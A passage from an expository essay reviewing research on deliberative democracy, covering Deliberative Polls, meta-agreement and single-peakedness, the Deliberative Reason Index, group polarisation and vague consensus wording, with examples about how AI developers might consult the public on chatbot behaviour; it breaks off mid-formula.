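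*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment on this question in the New Haven poll. In March 2002, 132 residents of the area discussed whether to expand the regional airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers randomly assigned 16 small groups to discuss either the airport on Saturday morning and tax revenue that afternoon, or the reverse. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday. Participants filled in the questionnaire before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

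Unlike the Dallas poll, the New Haven design separates the effect of the formal discussions from that of the reading and conversations at home. By Saturday lunchtime, everyone had received the same briefing on both issues, but each set of groups had formally discussed only one.

| S for each issue | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue, groups that discussed it first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
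| Tax revenue, groups that discussed it second | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport, groups that discussed it first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport, groups that discussed it second | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On tax revenue, S jumped in each set of groups when they discussed the subject and barely moved otherwise. Knowledge followed the same pattern. Over the first interval, the share of correct answers on tax revenue rose from 24 to 64 per cent in the groups that discussed it first, and from 27 to 34 per cent in the others. On the airport, S changed little, and in the first interval it rose more among people who had not yet formally discussed the airport.

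Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference to salience. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. This explanation is plausible, but the issues also differed in other ways, including the number of options, and we can't tell from comparing two issues which difference mattered.

The tax result is the strongest evidence that the formal sessions themselves bring rankings into line, but it comes from one weekend in one city. The standard errors, mostly around 0.05, are also calculated as if participants were independent, although people in the same small group had influenced one another that morning. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

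### Does a higher S mean that people understand the dispute in the same way?

People can produce the pattern in rankings that S describes without sharing an understanding of the issue. One participant might order the chatbot's options by how much they influence the user, and another by how much trouble they could cause the company. Both would put declining at one end and stating a view at the other, so their rankings could fit the same ordering perfectly. Their orderings would differ for a private chatbot that no journalist will see, because a frank opinion there has as much influence as before but carries little risk of scandal.

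Participants may also copy a ranking from politicians they trust. If the politicians' rankings are close to single-peaked, the copies will be too. List and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that the larger rises in single-peakedness among better-informed people count against it. But factual knowledge is only a proxy for thinking about the issue, and someone who has learned a lot over a weekend has probably also learned where the parties stand. The New Haven results are a somewhat better reason to doubt that copying explains everything. Sharing tax revenue had received so little public attention that most people can't have had a familiar party line to copy, although they could still have taken cues from the panel.

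Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that meta-agreement requires far more agreement than it appears to. If everyone accepted that only limiting the model's influence mattered, they would all put declining first, and so would agree on substance. To disagree along a single scale, they need two values, such as limiting influence and answering frankly, and they must accept that more of one always means less of the other.

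Participants also have to agree on the facts and on what the words mean. Someone who thinks a refusal has plenty of influence, because it makes the subject seem shameful, could accept "influence" as the issue and still put the options in a different order. Ottonelli and Porello point out that in many political arguments, people share a goal but disagree about which policy serves it, or they use a word such as "equality" for quite different ideas.

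Even people who agree on the scale and the order might not have single-peaked preferences. Ottonelli and Porello discuss an example from Jonathan Aldred, another critic of the theory, in which someone prefers both very long and very short hair to medium-length hair. In the chatbot case, this person would rank "both sides" last. Defenders of the theory reply that such a person must be judging by something else, perhaps candour. They may be right, but then the group had agreed only on the scale's name, and nobody could have known that before seeing the rankings. It is also not obviously irrational to dislike a mixture of two things more than either one alone.

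Ottonelli and Porello accept that deliberation may bring preferences closer to single-peakedness. They doubt that meta-agreement is the cause, and they wouldn't welcome it if it were, because it reduces many different outlooks to a contest between two poles. Their argument is strongest against complete meta-agreement, which requires everybody to see the issue in the same way. The polls never came near that, since S never exceeded 0.81 after deliberation. A rise from 0.52 to 0.80 could happen if only some participants came to share a scale. So the objection shows that S proves little about what people were thinking, but not that meta-agreement never happens.

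### What the simulations add

Simulations show that people's rankings can come to fit a shared ordering of the options without anyone discussing what the issue is. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) studied single-plateaued preferences, a looser version of single-peaked ones that allows indifference. For example, someone has such preferences if they like declining and "both sides" equally, and "state a view" less.

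*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, simulates deliberation among 3 to 99 participants, who start with random rankings of three options. They announce their rankings in turn, and after each announcement everyone else moves towards the speaker's ranking. How far they move depends on how much weight they give the speaker and how much they give themselves. After about three rounds, they usually agree or are too close together to move further. The participants don't give reasons or consider how the options are related.

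Rafiee Rad and Roy found that preferences tended to become closer to single-plateaued with or without meta-agreement. An earlier simulation, *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), similarly found that cycles became rarer when voters conformed to others with similar rankings, provided they conformed to a wide enough range of such voters.

Participants in the later model, however, finish at or near consensus, whereas in the real polls agreement on first choices fell for nine of the thirteen issues. So a general willingness to give way to others explains the real results poorly, even though it could raise S on its own.

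Who speaks first also matters in the model. In groups of 26 or more, Rafiee Rad and colleagues found that the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final one, or tied for closest, in 35 to 37 per cent of runs, compared with about 8 per cent for an ordinary participant. Preferences often became more nearly single-plateaued in the runs where early speakers had the most influence. A Deliberative Poll probably weakens this effect by spreading participants over many small groups, each with its own first speaker. An organiser who sees S rise in a single discussion group should be more suspicious of the rise.

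Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, tried to restore the missing part by having simulated participants discuss where the options stand on several policy questions as well as which option they prefer. Cycles became rarer and S rose, so the mechanism that List and colleagues describe can work, at least in a computer model.

To find out whether people come to agree on what they disagree about, researchers would have to ask participants, before and after deliberating, what they think the dispute is about and have them place the options on a scale themselves. The thirteen rankings don't include this information. A newer measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, comes closer by comparing people's reasons with their choices.

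### What this means for AI disputes that are already political

Some questions about AI resemble the question of sharing tax revenue in New Haven. Few people have a settled view on how easily a user should be able to override a chatbot's default tone, for example, and a weekend's discussion might well show them what the choice involves. Whether chatbots favour one political party is probably more like the airport or the monarchy, because people come to it with positions they have already defended in other arguments. A developer that convenes a mini-public on such a question shouldn't count on participants coming to agree about what divides them.

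The salient issues had plenty of room for improvement, even though the result on them was weak. After List and colleagues adjusted S to run from 0 at its minimum to 1, these issues started at an average of 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the low-salience ones. This counts against the explanation that years of public argument had already taught people how the options relate, leaving little for deliberation to do. Farrar and colleagues suggest that poor public debate may instead leave people entrenched in views they would not hold if they were well informed, and that a weekend may be too short to shift them.

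Entrenchment seems the more likely problem for a politicised dispute about AI. It also produced Rafiee Rad and Roy's most worrying result. When simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. None of the thirteen real polls showed this, but S fell among less-informed participants on salient issues, which is a reason to check for it. An overall average could hide a group in which the well informed now share a way of seeing the question and the rest differ more than before in how they see it.

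The evidence on salient issues is thin. It covers three issues with three options each, none of them about AI, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise in S. People's views still changed where S stayed flat. The Australians changed their majority winner, and the partisans in Dallas moved closer together on many of the most divisive questions in American politics. Deliberation on a politicised AI question might likewise change what people want without giving them a common account of the dispute.

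Riker, who doubted that majority decisions mean much, expected discussion to produce a shared view only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that low salience doesn't mean low importance, since many important issues get little attention at any given moment. This gives AI developers a reason to consult people early, before a question about model behaviour becomes a test of party loyalty.

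Options with a natural order may help as well. Sharing tax revenue had the clearest order, from full local control to compulsory sharing, and it produced the largest rise in S of all thirteen issues. The airport options ranged from ending passenger flights to adding more, and the airport was the only salient issue where S rose. A developer could similarly ask how readily a model should give its opinion, on a scale from "never" to "whenever asked". But the organisers would be choosing the scale, and participants who think the real issue is who owns the model, or what it was trained on, could not express that objection on it. Their rankings might still look single-peaked.

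## Do people's choices come to match their reasons?

The rankings in those thirteen cases show what participants wanted but not why. To find out whether deliberation brings people's choices into line with their reasons, researchers have to ask about both.

### Accepting a view without sharing it

The political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, prepared the ground with an idea they call meta-consensus. It is wider than agreement on a single scale and has three types:

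- **Normative:** people accept the other side's values as legitimate, without agreeing on which values should come first.
- **Epistemic:** people accept the other side's factual claims as credible and relevant, without agreeing that they are true.
- **Preference:** people agree on which options deserve consideration, or on how the options relate to one another. The shared scale that List and colleagues looked for is one version of this.

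Under full meta-consensus, someone who wants a chatbot to decline questions about abortion could still hold that preference. She would accept that wanting a frank answer is reasonable, find it credible that refusals send users to worse sources, and agree that the options being considered are the right ones.

Dryzek and Niemeyer test the idea on a dialogue about HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado. The 60 to 70 participants included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. An activist wanted the group to stop treating AIDS as a moral issue, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral issue. Neither side converted the other, but after a long series of mediated meetings they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit people with "a range of moral perspectives". They also accepted both moral education in schools and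 sexually explicit material aimed at the gay community, although each side still objected to one of these.

The written sentence alone could easily have been surface consensus, but that is less likely because both sides also accepted specific policies they disliked. The truce was still narrow. The mediator sent everyone home when a discussion began about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice.

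Meta-consensus also has to leave some views out. Dryzek and Niemeyer would not extend it to Nazi values or crackpot science, for example. A developer that asked participants to recognise every legitimate view about abortion would need a way to decide which views are legitimate.

### How the index works

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether people who share reasons also share choices, and whether people who differ on one differ about as much on the other. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, calculate it in five steps:

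1. Each participant privately rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, drawn from real public debate. The statements cover values, beliefs and experience as well as formal arguments.
2. Each participant ranks a short list of options, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate, and then how closely their rankings do. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means opposite orders.
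4. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on reasons along the bottom and agreement on options up the side. They then measure how far the point lies from the diagonal line on which the two are equal.
5. They combine the distances for all pairs into one score for the group.

If *r* is a pair's correlation on reasons and *p* is its correlation on options, the distance from the line is

d = |r − p| / √2.

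Suppose Ana and Ben have a correlation of 0.8 on reasons but only 0.2 on options. Their distance is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. They care about nearly the same things but want the chatbot to do different things, so at least one of them may not have thought through what the options involve. Carla and Dev have a correlation of 0.1 on both. They agree about very little, but their distance is zero because the two correlations are equal.

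Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula for a whole group:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |r − p| over all pairs).

If half the pairs in a group were like Ana and Ben and half like Carla and Dev, the average would be 0.3 and the DRI would be 0.4. A group with every pair on the line scores 1, whether its members agree or not. Random answers give a score close to 0.

*Deliberative reason index* (2022), a handbook chapter on the method, counts it as an advantage that researchers can evaluate an outcome without deciding which reasons are good or which option is right. But the DRI measures only how consistently a group connects reasons to choices, so it can't show whether anyone's reasons actually support their choice. If every participant reversed their ranking of the options, so that the strongest conservationists favored paving the rainforest, every correlation between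 two people would stay the same, and so would the score.

### A road through the rainforest

The most dramatic result comes from a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. Twelve people spent four days considering the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest. They rated 42 statements and ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it. The table combines scores from Niemeyer and colleagues with figures from Niemeyer and Dryzek's *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007).

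| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation on reasons | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation on options | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| DRI | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Jurors who ranked closing the road first | 2 | 7 |
| Jurors who ranked closing the road last | 7 | 0 |

The jurors' reasons changed much less than their choices. Before the jury met, campaigners had argued over two vivid claims, that erosion from the road was destroying coral reefs and that local people depended on the road for access. The jurors largely stopped believing these claims. They worried more about the development the road would bring into the forest, and learned of another route for residents. Niemeyer and colleagues conclude that most jurors had cared about the rainforest all along, but political campaigning had kept this concern from shaping their choices.

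Niemeyer and Dryzek also tested a simpler explanation, that the jurors had never thought much about the road and were giving fairly arbitrary answers at the start. They divided the jurors into those who leaned most towards preservation and the rest. Before deliberation, pairs within each camp who agreed more on reasons also tended to agree slightly more on options. Pairs from different camps who agreed more on reasons tended to agree less on options, with a correlation of −0.27. This suggests that the jurors did have views, but that the camps connected reasons to options differently. After deliberation, the correlation across the camps was 0.75. With only 12 jurors, some of whom had changed camps by then, this is weak evidence at best.

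The Queensland score also rose largely because the jurors came to agree more on what to do (substantive agreement), although five of the twelve still preferred to keep the road open. The number of jurors whose rankings fitted a single shared ordering rose only from nine to ten, so a researcher looking for single-peaked preferences would have missed most of the change.

### What happened in nineteen forums

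Niemeyer and colleagues studied the 19 forums for which they had suitable data, all in Western countries. Seventeen were mini-publics, and the other two brought together stakeholders, people with a direct interest in the issue. Of the 722 people who deliberated, 387 completed the surveys the researchers needed.

The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the average gain was 0.113. By Flechtner's formula, the average difference between a pair's two correlations therefore shrank by about 0.06. Niemeyer and colleagues call the gain substantial because most groups score between 0 and 1. It looks more modest relative to the variation in gains across forums, which had a standard deviation of about 0.16. Flechtner reports a similar average gain of 0.099 (confidence interval 0.026 to 0.196) in twelve citizens' assemblies, some of which were apparently among the 19 forums.

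A study in Uppsala, Sweden, provides the best evidence that deliberation itself causes the gain. Two deliberating groups and a control group began with similar scores and filled in the questionnaire at the same two times. The DRI rose substantially in both deliberating groups but not in the control group, so answering the same questions twice can't account for the rise.

Education, age and sex made little consistent difference across the 19 forums. Veri (2024), in *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged*, looked instead at how often people vote, using three four-day panels on climate change in the Swiss canton of Zurich. The average score rose from 0.03 to 0.37 among participants who seldom or never voted, and from 0.22 to 0.32 among regular voters. This is encouraging for a developer that wants to hear from people who ignore politics, but the result comes from 45 respondents and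 no control group. Veri also found several outliers, which matter more than usual because one person's unusual answers affect every pair that includes them.

### Group building, complexity and power

The strongest influence on the gain was group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together. Niemeyer and colleagues divide it into five levels. At the third and most common level, organisers tell participants how to behave. At the fourth, participants write their own rules, nearly always choosing principles such as respect and listening. The fifth adds mindfulness exercises to make people more aware of their own reasoning. Each step up was associated with a DRI about 0.076 higher, although the increase may have differed between levels.

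Group building may work by making people less suspicious of one another's motives, and so more willing to take an unwelcome argument seriously. Group building seemed to matter most on complex issues, which Niemeyer and colleagues define as having a broad remit, a lot of technical content or a wide geographical reach. Complexity reduced the gain in groups with little preparation, but this reduction disappeared somewhere above the fourth level of group building. However, only one forum, the better of the two deliberating groups in Uppsala, reached the fifth level, and it may have done better for other reasons, such as who happened to be in it.

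How an AI model should behave is a complex issue by this definition, since it is technical and affects people in many countries. A developer would therefore have good reason to let participants spend the first morning writing their own rules. This takes little time, though the evidence for its effect comes mostly from comparing forums that differed in many ways.

Forums whose participants expected more influence on policy tended to score higher on simple issues. On the most complex issues they tended to score lower, though the differences were significant only between the highest and lowest levels of expected influence. The scores on complex issues run against organisers' common assumption that people reason better when they know the result will count. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that people with power are tempted to push strategically for their favourite option instead of weighing the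 others.

In one of the forums, committed climate sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were in the room, and left once they saw that they would not get their way. The remaining group's DRI then improved. Driving out dissenters can therefore raise the score, which should worry anyone who uses it to judge a consultation. A developer would need to report who left as well as how the score changed.

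### What an expected vote does

A follow-up analysis in 2025 added three Swiss mini-publics to the original 19 forums and looked for combinations of conditions that went with large or small gains. The DRI rose significantly in 14 of the 22 forums and fell significantly in one. The changes in the other seven could have been due to chance.

Ordinary citizens made large gains in long forums with strong group building, no vote at the end and little direct influence on policy. They also did well on simple issues where their recommendation had real influence, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Gains were small or absent in short forums that expected a vote, had no group building and had little influence on policy. Stakeholders with real power over the decision also did poorly.

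A vote may change what participants are trying to do. People who expect one have a reason to count supporters and defend a side, and they can fall back on the preferences they arrived with. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote during a short forum seems to have turned an open discussion into a contest between fixed positions.

However, none of the 22 forums combined a vote with group building. Those that voted had also done little to prepare their members, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from the vote. Citizens' assemblies normally have to vote on their recommendations, and this evidence is too weak to show that they shouldn't. But it does give organisers a reason to hold the vote late and collect private ratings and rankings first.

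### How far to trust the score

The evidence is small. A typical forum contributed about 20 respondents, little more than half of those who deliberated. Thirty-nine people served as controls, compared with 387 who deliberated. Some forums had no controls, so outside events could have caused the changes seen there.

The score also depends on which statements the researchers choose. Suppose the questionnaire about chatbots leaves out who owns the model. Two people who agree on every listed statement but differ over ownership may rank the options differently, and the DRI will count them as inconsistent only because the list is incomplete. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, says researchers usually compile these lists by hand from long interviews and media coverage. The work is slow, follows no standard procedure and is open to bias. He used a language model to draft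 statements from a large collection of news articles, which covers more material but may still miss opinions that newspapers rarely print.

The list of options also affects the score. With three options, the correlation between two people's rankings can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so one person swapping their first two choices can move a pair far from the line. A developer would do better with five or more distinct options, such as declining only when an election is near or giving a view only after a summary of both sides. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that scores from different questionnaires are not strictly comparable, and they use a statistical model with a separate starting level for each forum.

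They also reply to three other explanations for the gains. One is pressure to conform, which they argue should lower the DRI because people would come to agree on the options without coming to agree on the reasons. But in Queensland and many of the other forums, people began by agreeing more on reasons than on options, and in such a group, adopting the majority's choice would raise the DRI. Their better reply is that pairs who still disagreed on both reasons and options also moved closer to the line.

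They accept that the information in briefings may produce part of the gain, but say that formal discussion has at least as strong an effect. As in Dallas, the two effects are hard to separate.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that participants adopt an expert's framing of the issue. If everyone learns from the same speaker that the chatbot question is about influence over users, they may all start to connect their reasons to the options as the speaker did. Niemeyer and colleagues respond that participants hear from advocates on several sides, so a single framing would have to be unusually comprehensive and persuasive to have this effect. They found no sign that expert framing caused the changes, and they see nothing wrong with people adopting an expert's framework after thinking it over.

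This reply is reasonable for a forum with a balanced panel, but less reassuring when an AI company writes the briefing and invites the experts, because outsiders know less about how these models work and may have no rival framework to offer. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that elites can manufacture meta-consensus with popular symbols. They suggest that this may have happened before the Australian poll on becoming a republic, when campaigners attacked the proposal as a "politician's republic" and many voters came to see it as a choice between elitist and non-elitist options. A company could check for a similar effect by randomly assigning groups to briefings that frame the issue differently. If the DRI rose in every group but each group adopted the account in its own briefing, much of the increase would be due to the briefings.

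## How much agreement comes from group pressure or vague wording?

Even with a neutral briefing, participants can agree for poor reasons. Some may go along with their group, and others may endorse a sentence that each of them reads differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats the first as a serious danger of deliberation but defends some versions of the second.

### Why talking can make people more extreme

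Sunstein (1999) argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* that discussion usually pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. For example, people who mildly support gun control tend to support it strongly after talking to one another. This effect, called group polarisation, can also drive two political camps apart if each talks only to itself.

The early evidence came from decisions about risk. J.A.F. Stoner asked groups of students to reach unanimous decisions on questions such as whether someone should leave a secure job for a company with an uncertain future. Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their typical member had beforehand. When the students then gave their private opinions, 39 per cent had moved towards risk and 16 per cent towards caution. Later experiments found a shift towards caution on questions where people started out cautious.

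One of Sunstein's two main explanations is that the group draws on a limited pool of arguments. Suppose six people all lean towards wanting a chatbot to decline questions about abortion. Each brings two or three arguments, mostly for declining, and hears a dozen more from the others. Nobody mentions that a voter might need help understanding a ballot measure. All six may respond sensibly to what they hear and leave more certain than they arrived, without anyone giving in to pressure.

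The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen, as holding the right sort of position relative to the group. A woman who thinks she is more careful about AI than most people may discover that the others are just as careful, and take a more cautious position to stay ahead of them. Sunstein distinguishes this from conformity, which would pull people towards the middle of the group. In some experiments, just learning where others stood shifted people's positions about half as much as a discussion did.

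People also conform to groups. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several others, who were secretly working for him, give an obviously wrong answer. People normally made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but under this pressure the rate rose to 36.8 per cent. A single ally who answered correctly cut the errors by three-quarters, and people also made far fewer when they could answer privately. Nobody in Asch's experiments gave reasons, so this was not deliberation, but the results are a good reason not to measure agreement by a show of hands.

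Discussion can also favour whichever side has the easier case to make. In a study of mock juries that Sunstein describes, deliberation pushed damages against companies above the median juror's figure, even when that figure was low. It seems easier to argue for sending a company a message than for restraint. A panel on chatbots could have a similar problem, since a question like "what if a vulnerable teenager asks?" is much quicker to raise than to answer.

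### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the theory on 63 Colorado citizens. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed the same issues in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

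Opinions within the groups also became more alike, while the division between the two cities grew significantly. An organiser who sat in on only the Boulder groups could have reported a growing consensus on all three issues.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. The paper appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not a second confirmation, but it helps explain the result. People who were only going along with the group could have returned to their old opinions on an anonymous form, so the shift looks more like a real change of mind, which a one-sided pool of arguments would produce.

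The experiment was small, and it deliberately brought together people from places with a strong political leaning. Its result is a good reason to worry about a comment thread where enthusiasts for one AI company talk to each other. Mini-publics chosen by lot and split into mixed groups are different, and there is much more evidence about them.

### What happened in 2,601 cases

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for these problems in 21 Deliberative Polls, including ones on the Australian republic and Texas electricity. They counted each small group's discussion of each issue as one case, which gave them 2,601. With every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated three quantities for each case:

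- **Homogenisation** is *s*₁ − *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the group's opinions before and after. It is positive if members became more alike.
- **Polarisation** is how far the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale.
- **Domination** is how far the group's average moved towards the starting average of its socially advantaged members, such as the men.

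Movement the other way counts as negative. If a group's average goes from 0.6 to 0.7, its polarisation is +0.1. If its men started at an average of 0.5, its domination by men is −0.1, because the group moved away from them.

| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
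| Domination by the better off | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by those with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These averages are tiny, whereas they should be well above zero if group pressure were driving the results. The groups also moved slightly more often towards the middle than towards an extreme. The average participant moved by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, so unchanged opinions don't explain the small averages.

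The figure for homogenisation means that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the typical spread of opinion within a group would have shrunk by only 0.13 points. Members changed their minds a good deal, but deliberation brought them little closer to agreement. This small effect makes conformity a less likely explanation for the narrowing between parties in Dallas, although that poll was not one of the 21.

Averages across groups can hide bad cases. Some groups did become more extreme, and in some the average opinion moved towards that of the men or the graduates. A developer can expect much of this to cancel out across 20 groups, but not if it convenes a single panel of 12 people.

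Averages near zero also don't show that people reasoned well, since random changes in participants' answers would produce much the same result. Luskin and colleagues infer good deliberation partly from a theory about how politics distorts people's opinions before they arrive. They assume that the forces pushing people towards extremes, such as partisan media, are about as strong as those keeping them near the middle, such as inattention. Sensible discussion should then undo both, with no strong overall shift towards the extremes or the middle. The theory is plausible, but nobody can observe the opinions people would hold with unlimited information and time to think.

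### Like-minded groups with a moderator

The Colorado groups differed from Deliberative Polls in several ways at once. Two Finnish experiments help separate the effect of who is in the group from the effect of how they talk.

In 2012, researchers in the Turku region scored people's attitudes to immigration from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most permissive) and left out those near the middle. They randomly assigned willing participants to like-minded groups, to mixed groups with four people from each side, or to a control group that only filled in questionnaires. The 207 people who attended heard a factual briefing and talked for most of a day. Each discussion group had a trained moderator and rules about listening and giving reasons.

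Opponents of immigration became more permissive by 1.8 points on average in the mixed groups. They also became more permissive, by 0.67 points, when they talked only to one another, which is the opposite of what Sunstein's account predicts. Supporters did not move significantly in mixed groups and became slightly more permissive in like-minded ones.

The result for like-minded groups is less impressive when compared with the control group. Opponents of immigration in the control group became 0.49 points more permissive without attending anything, so the discussion added perhaps 0.2 points. Supporters in the control group became 0.51 points less permissive, which makes the small rise among supporters who met only with each other look more like polarisation. The opponents who accepted an invitation but stayed away were also more hostile to immigration than those who came.

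In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found that participants in this experiment who became more extreme had similar social backgrounds, knowledge and feelings to those who became more moderate. Lindell and colleagues also dispute the usual assumption that moving to an extreme is a suspicious outcome and moving to the middle a good one. They have a point, since the researchers' wording determines where the middle of a scale falls.

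The second experiment varied the discussion rules. Finnish-speaking pupils have to study Swedish, the language of a small minority, and many people resent this. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, had 187 Finnish speakers talk for two hours in like-minded groups, either favourable to Swedish or critical of it. They randomly gave some groups rules and an active moderator, and left the others to talk freely while the moderator looked on. Everyone received the same factual information.

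On a 14-point scale, opinions became 0.31 points more extreme in the free discussions and 0.16 points less extreme in the moderated ones. In the free discussions, supporters of Swedish became 0.37 points more favourable, but the shift among critics was too small to distinguish from chance. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same overall pattern, apparently from the same experiment.

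These effects are small, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. The results are still the best evidence that rules and moderation matter, because the researchers assigned them at random.

### Which parts of the design matter

Mixing the groups probably helps most. In the immigration experiment, opponents moved nearly three times as far in groups that included supporters as in like-minded groups, and 14 of 44 crossed to the other side of the scale, compared with six of 42. Sunstein also expects groups drawn equally from two extremes to move toward the middle. But he points out that nobody can decide which views a group needs without first making some judgement about the question. For the chatbot, someone has to decide whether a balanced panel means equal numbers for and against abortion, or equal numbers for and against the model stating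 a view.

Rules and a moderator have randomised evidence behind them, but only as a package. Lindell and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

A balanced briefing alone does not seem to prevent polarisation. Sunstein credits the briefing materials for the lack of polarisation in Fishkin's polls, because they supply arguments that the participants wouldn't have thought of. But the groups that talked freely about Swedish also had a neutral information pack, and they still became more extreme. Their pack contained mostly history and law, so a briefing that set out the arguments on each side might have done better.

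Private answers remove the reason to fake agreement, although in Colorado they did nothing to prevent one-sided persuasion. Anonymity during the discussion can also increase polarisation. In an experiment Sunstein describes, people who discussed political issues by computer polarised most when they couldn't see one another and the organisers had stressed that they belonged to the same group. An online consultation should therefore keep questionnaire answers private, but avoid making the discussion anonymous while emphasising a shared group identity.

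Luskin and colleagues think it also matters that groups don't have to reach a verdict. Asking a group for consensus rewards people for joining an emerging majority, and shows of hands along the way do the same more subtly. This fits the poor results of the short forums that expected a vote. It also fits Stoner's results, since his groups had to be unanimous. But Luskin and colleagues concede that there is little systematic evidence on what each feature does. The case against verdicts rests mostly on plausibility until someone randomly assigns some groups to reach one and others not to.

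### When everyone agrees with the sentence

A group can reach a verdict without anyone changing their mind. Luskin and colleagues note that compromise implies that people's underlying opinions have not converged. In a citizens' assembly, the vaguer the common text is, the more members can sign it.

The Swedish question shows how far general and specific answers can diverge. More than 7,300 Finnish speakers answered Lindell and colleagues' recruitment survey. Sixty-six per cent agreed that it would be bad if Swedish died out in Finland, and 60 per cent called it an essential part of Finnish society, but 73 per cent wanted Swedish lessons to be voluntary. At least 39 per cent (66 + 73 − 100) must have wanted both to keep the language alive and to end compulsory lessons.

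Those people aren't contradicting themselves, because they may think the language would survive anyway, or that compulsion breeds resentment. But a minister who knew only about the 66 per cent wouldn't know whether to keep the lessons compulsory. In March 2015, the Finnish parliament voted 134 to 48 to do so.

"The model should be fair and balanced" is at least as vague. One person who agrees with it may want equal space for both sides of the abortion debate, while another may want the space to reflect how many people hold each view.

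Sunstein defends such agreements, which he calls incompletely theorised. In one kind, people agree on an outcome for different reasons. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it and another because it might yield a medicine, and they can pass a law without settling whether God exists. In the other kind, people accept an abstraction, such as freedom of speech, without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. Countries write constitutions this way. He thinks such agreements let people with very different convictions live together, let them show each other respect by not forcing anyone to give up their deepest beliefs, and leave room for opinions to change.

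A developer can often act on agreement about an outcome even when participants have different reasons for it. Suppose participants agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell users how to vote. One is afraid of corporate power, another doesn't trust the model's facts, and a third thinks voting is a private matter. The company can still write that rule and train the model to follow it.

People who support the same rule for different reasons can disagree about cases it doesn't cover. Suppose a user lists her priorities and asks which party's programme fits them best. A participant who worried about facts might accept an answer if the model proved accurate enough, but one who feared corporate power might not accept it at any level of accuracy. New cases come up constantly, so a developer needs to record people's reasons along with the rule, even where those reasons conflict.

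Agreement on an abstract principle is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a constitution. A constitution can be vague because courts interpret it, and they hear both sides, publish their reasons, and sometimes overrule themselves. A chatbot has to answer the user immediately. If "fair" has no settled meaning, the people who write the training examples or grade the model's answers will supply one, perhaps without noticing that they have made a political choice. This leaves the decision to the company's staff, even though the company can still report that 95 per cent of people support its rule.

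Agreeing on a vague principle and letting someone else decide how it applies can be legitimate if people know they are doing it. Participants could agree on "fair and balanced", say who should decide the disputed cases, and ask to see the decisions. A vague principle also rules some things out. For example, nearly everyone who wants fairness would object to a model that invented a quotation to discredit one side. Vague wording is harder to defend when a developer treats support for the words as support for whatever the model does in cases where people disagree.

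### Testing for surface consensus

An organiser can check in several ways whether agreement comes from group pressure or vague wording. None of these checks is an established standard, but each is based on how these problems arise.

The simplest check is to ask people again in private, both right away and months later. If support for a recommendation falls as soon as people answer alone, some of them were probably going along with the group. If it falls over the following months, they may have forgotten the arguments or reacted to events, so a control group needs to answer at the same times. The effect of a discussion can also last or grow. Three weeks after the immigration experiment, opponents who had met in like-minded groups had become even more permissive.

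A more revealing test is to apply the statement to concrete cases. Everyone who endorsed "fair and balanced" could read the same 20 conversations and choose, for each one, which of three responses the principle requires. The organiser then works out how often two endorsers picked at random would choose the same response. For a single case, this is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃²,

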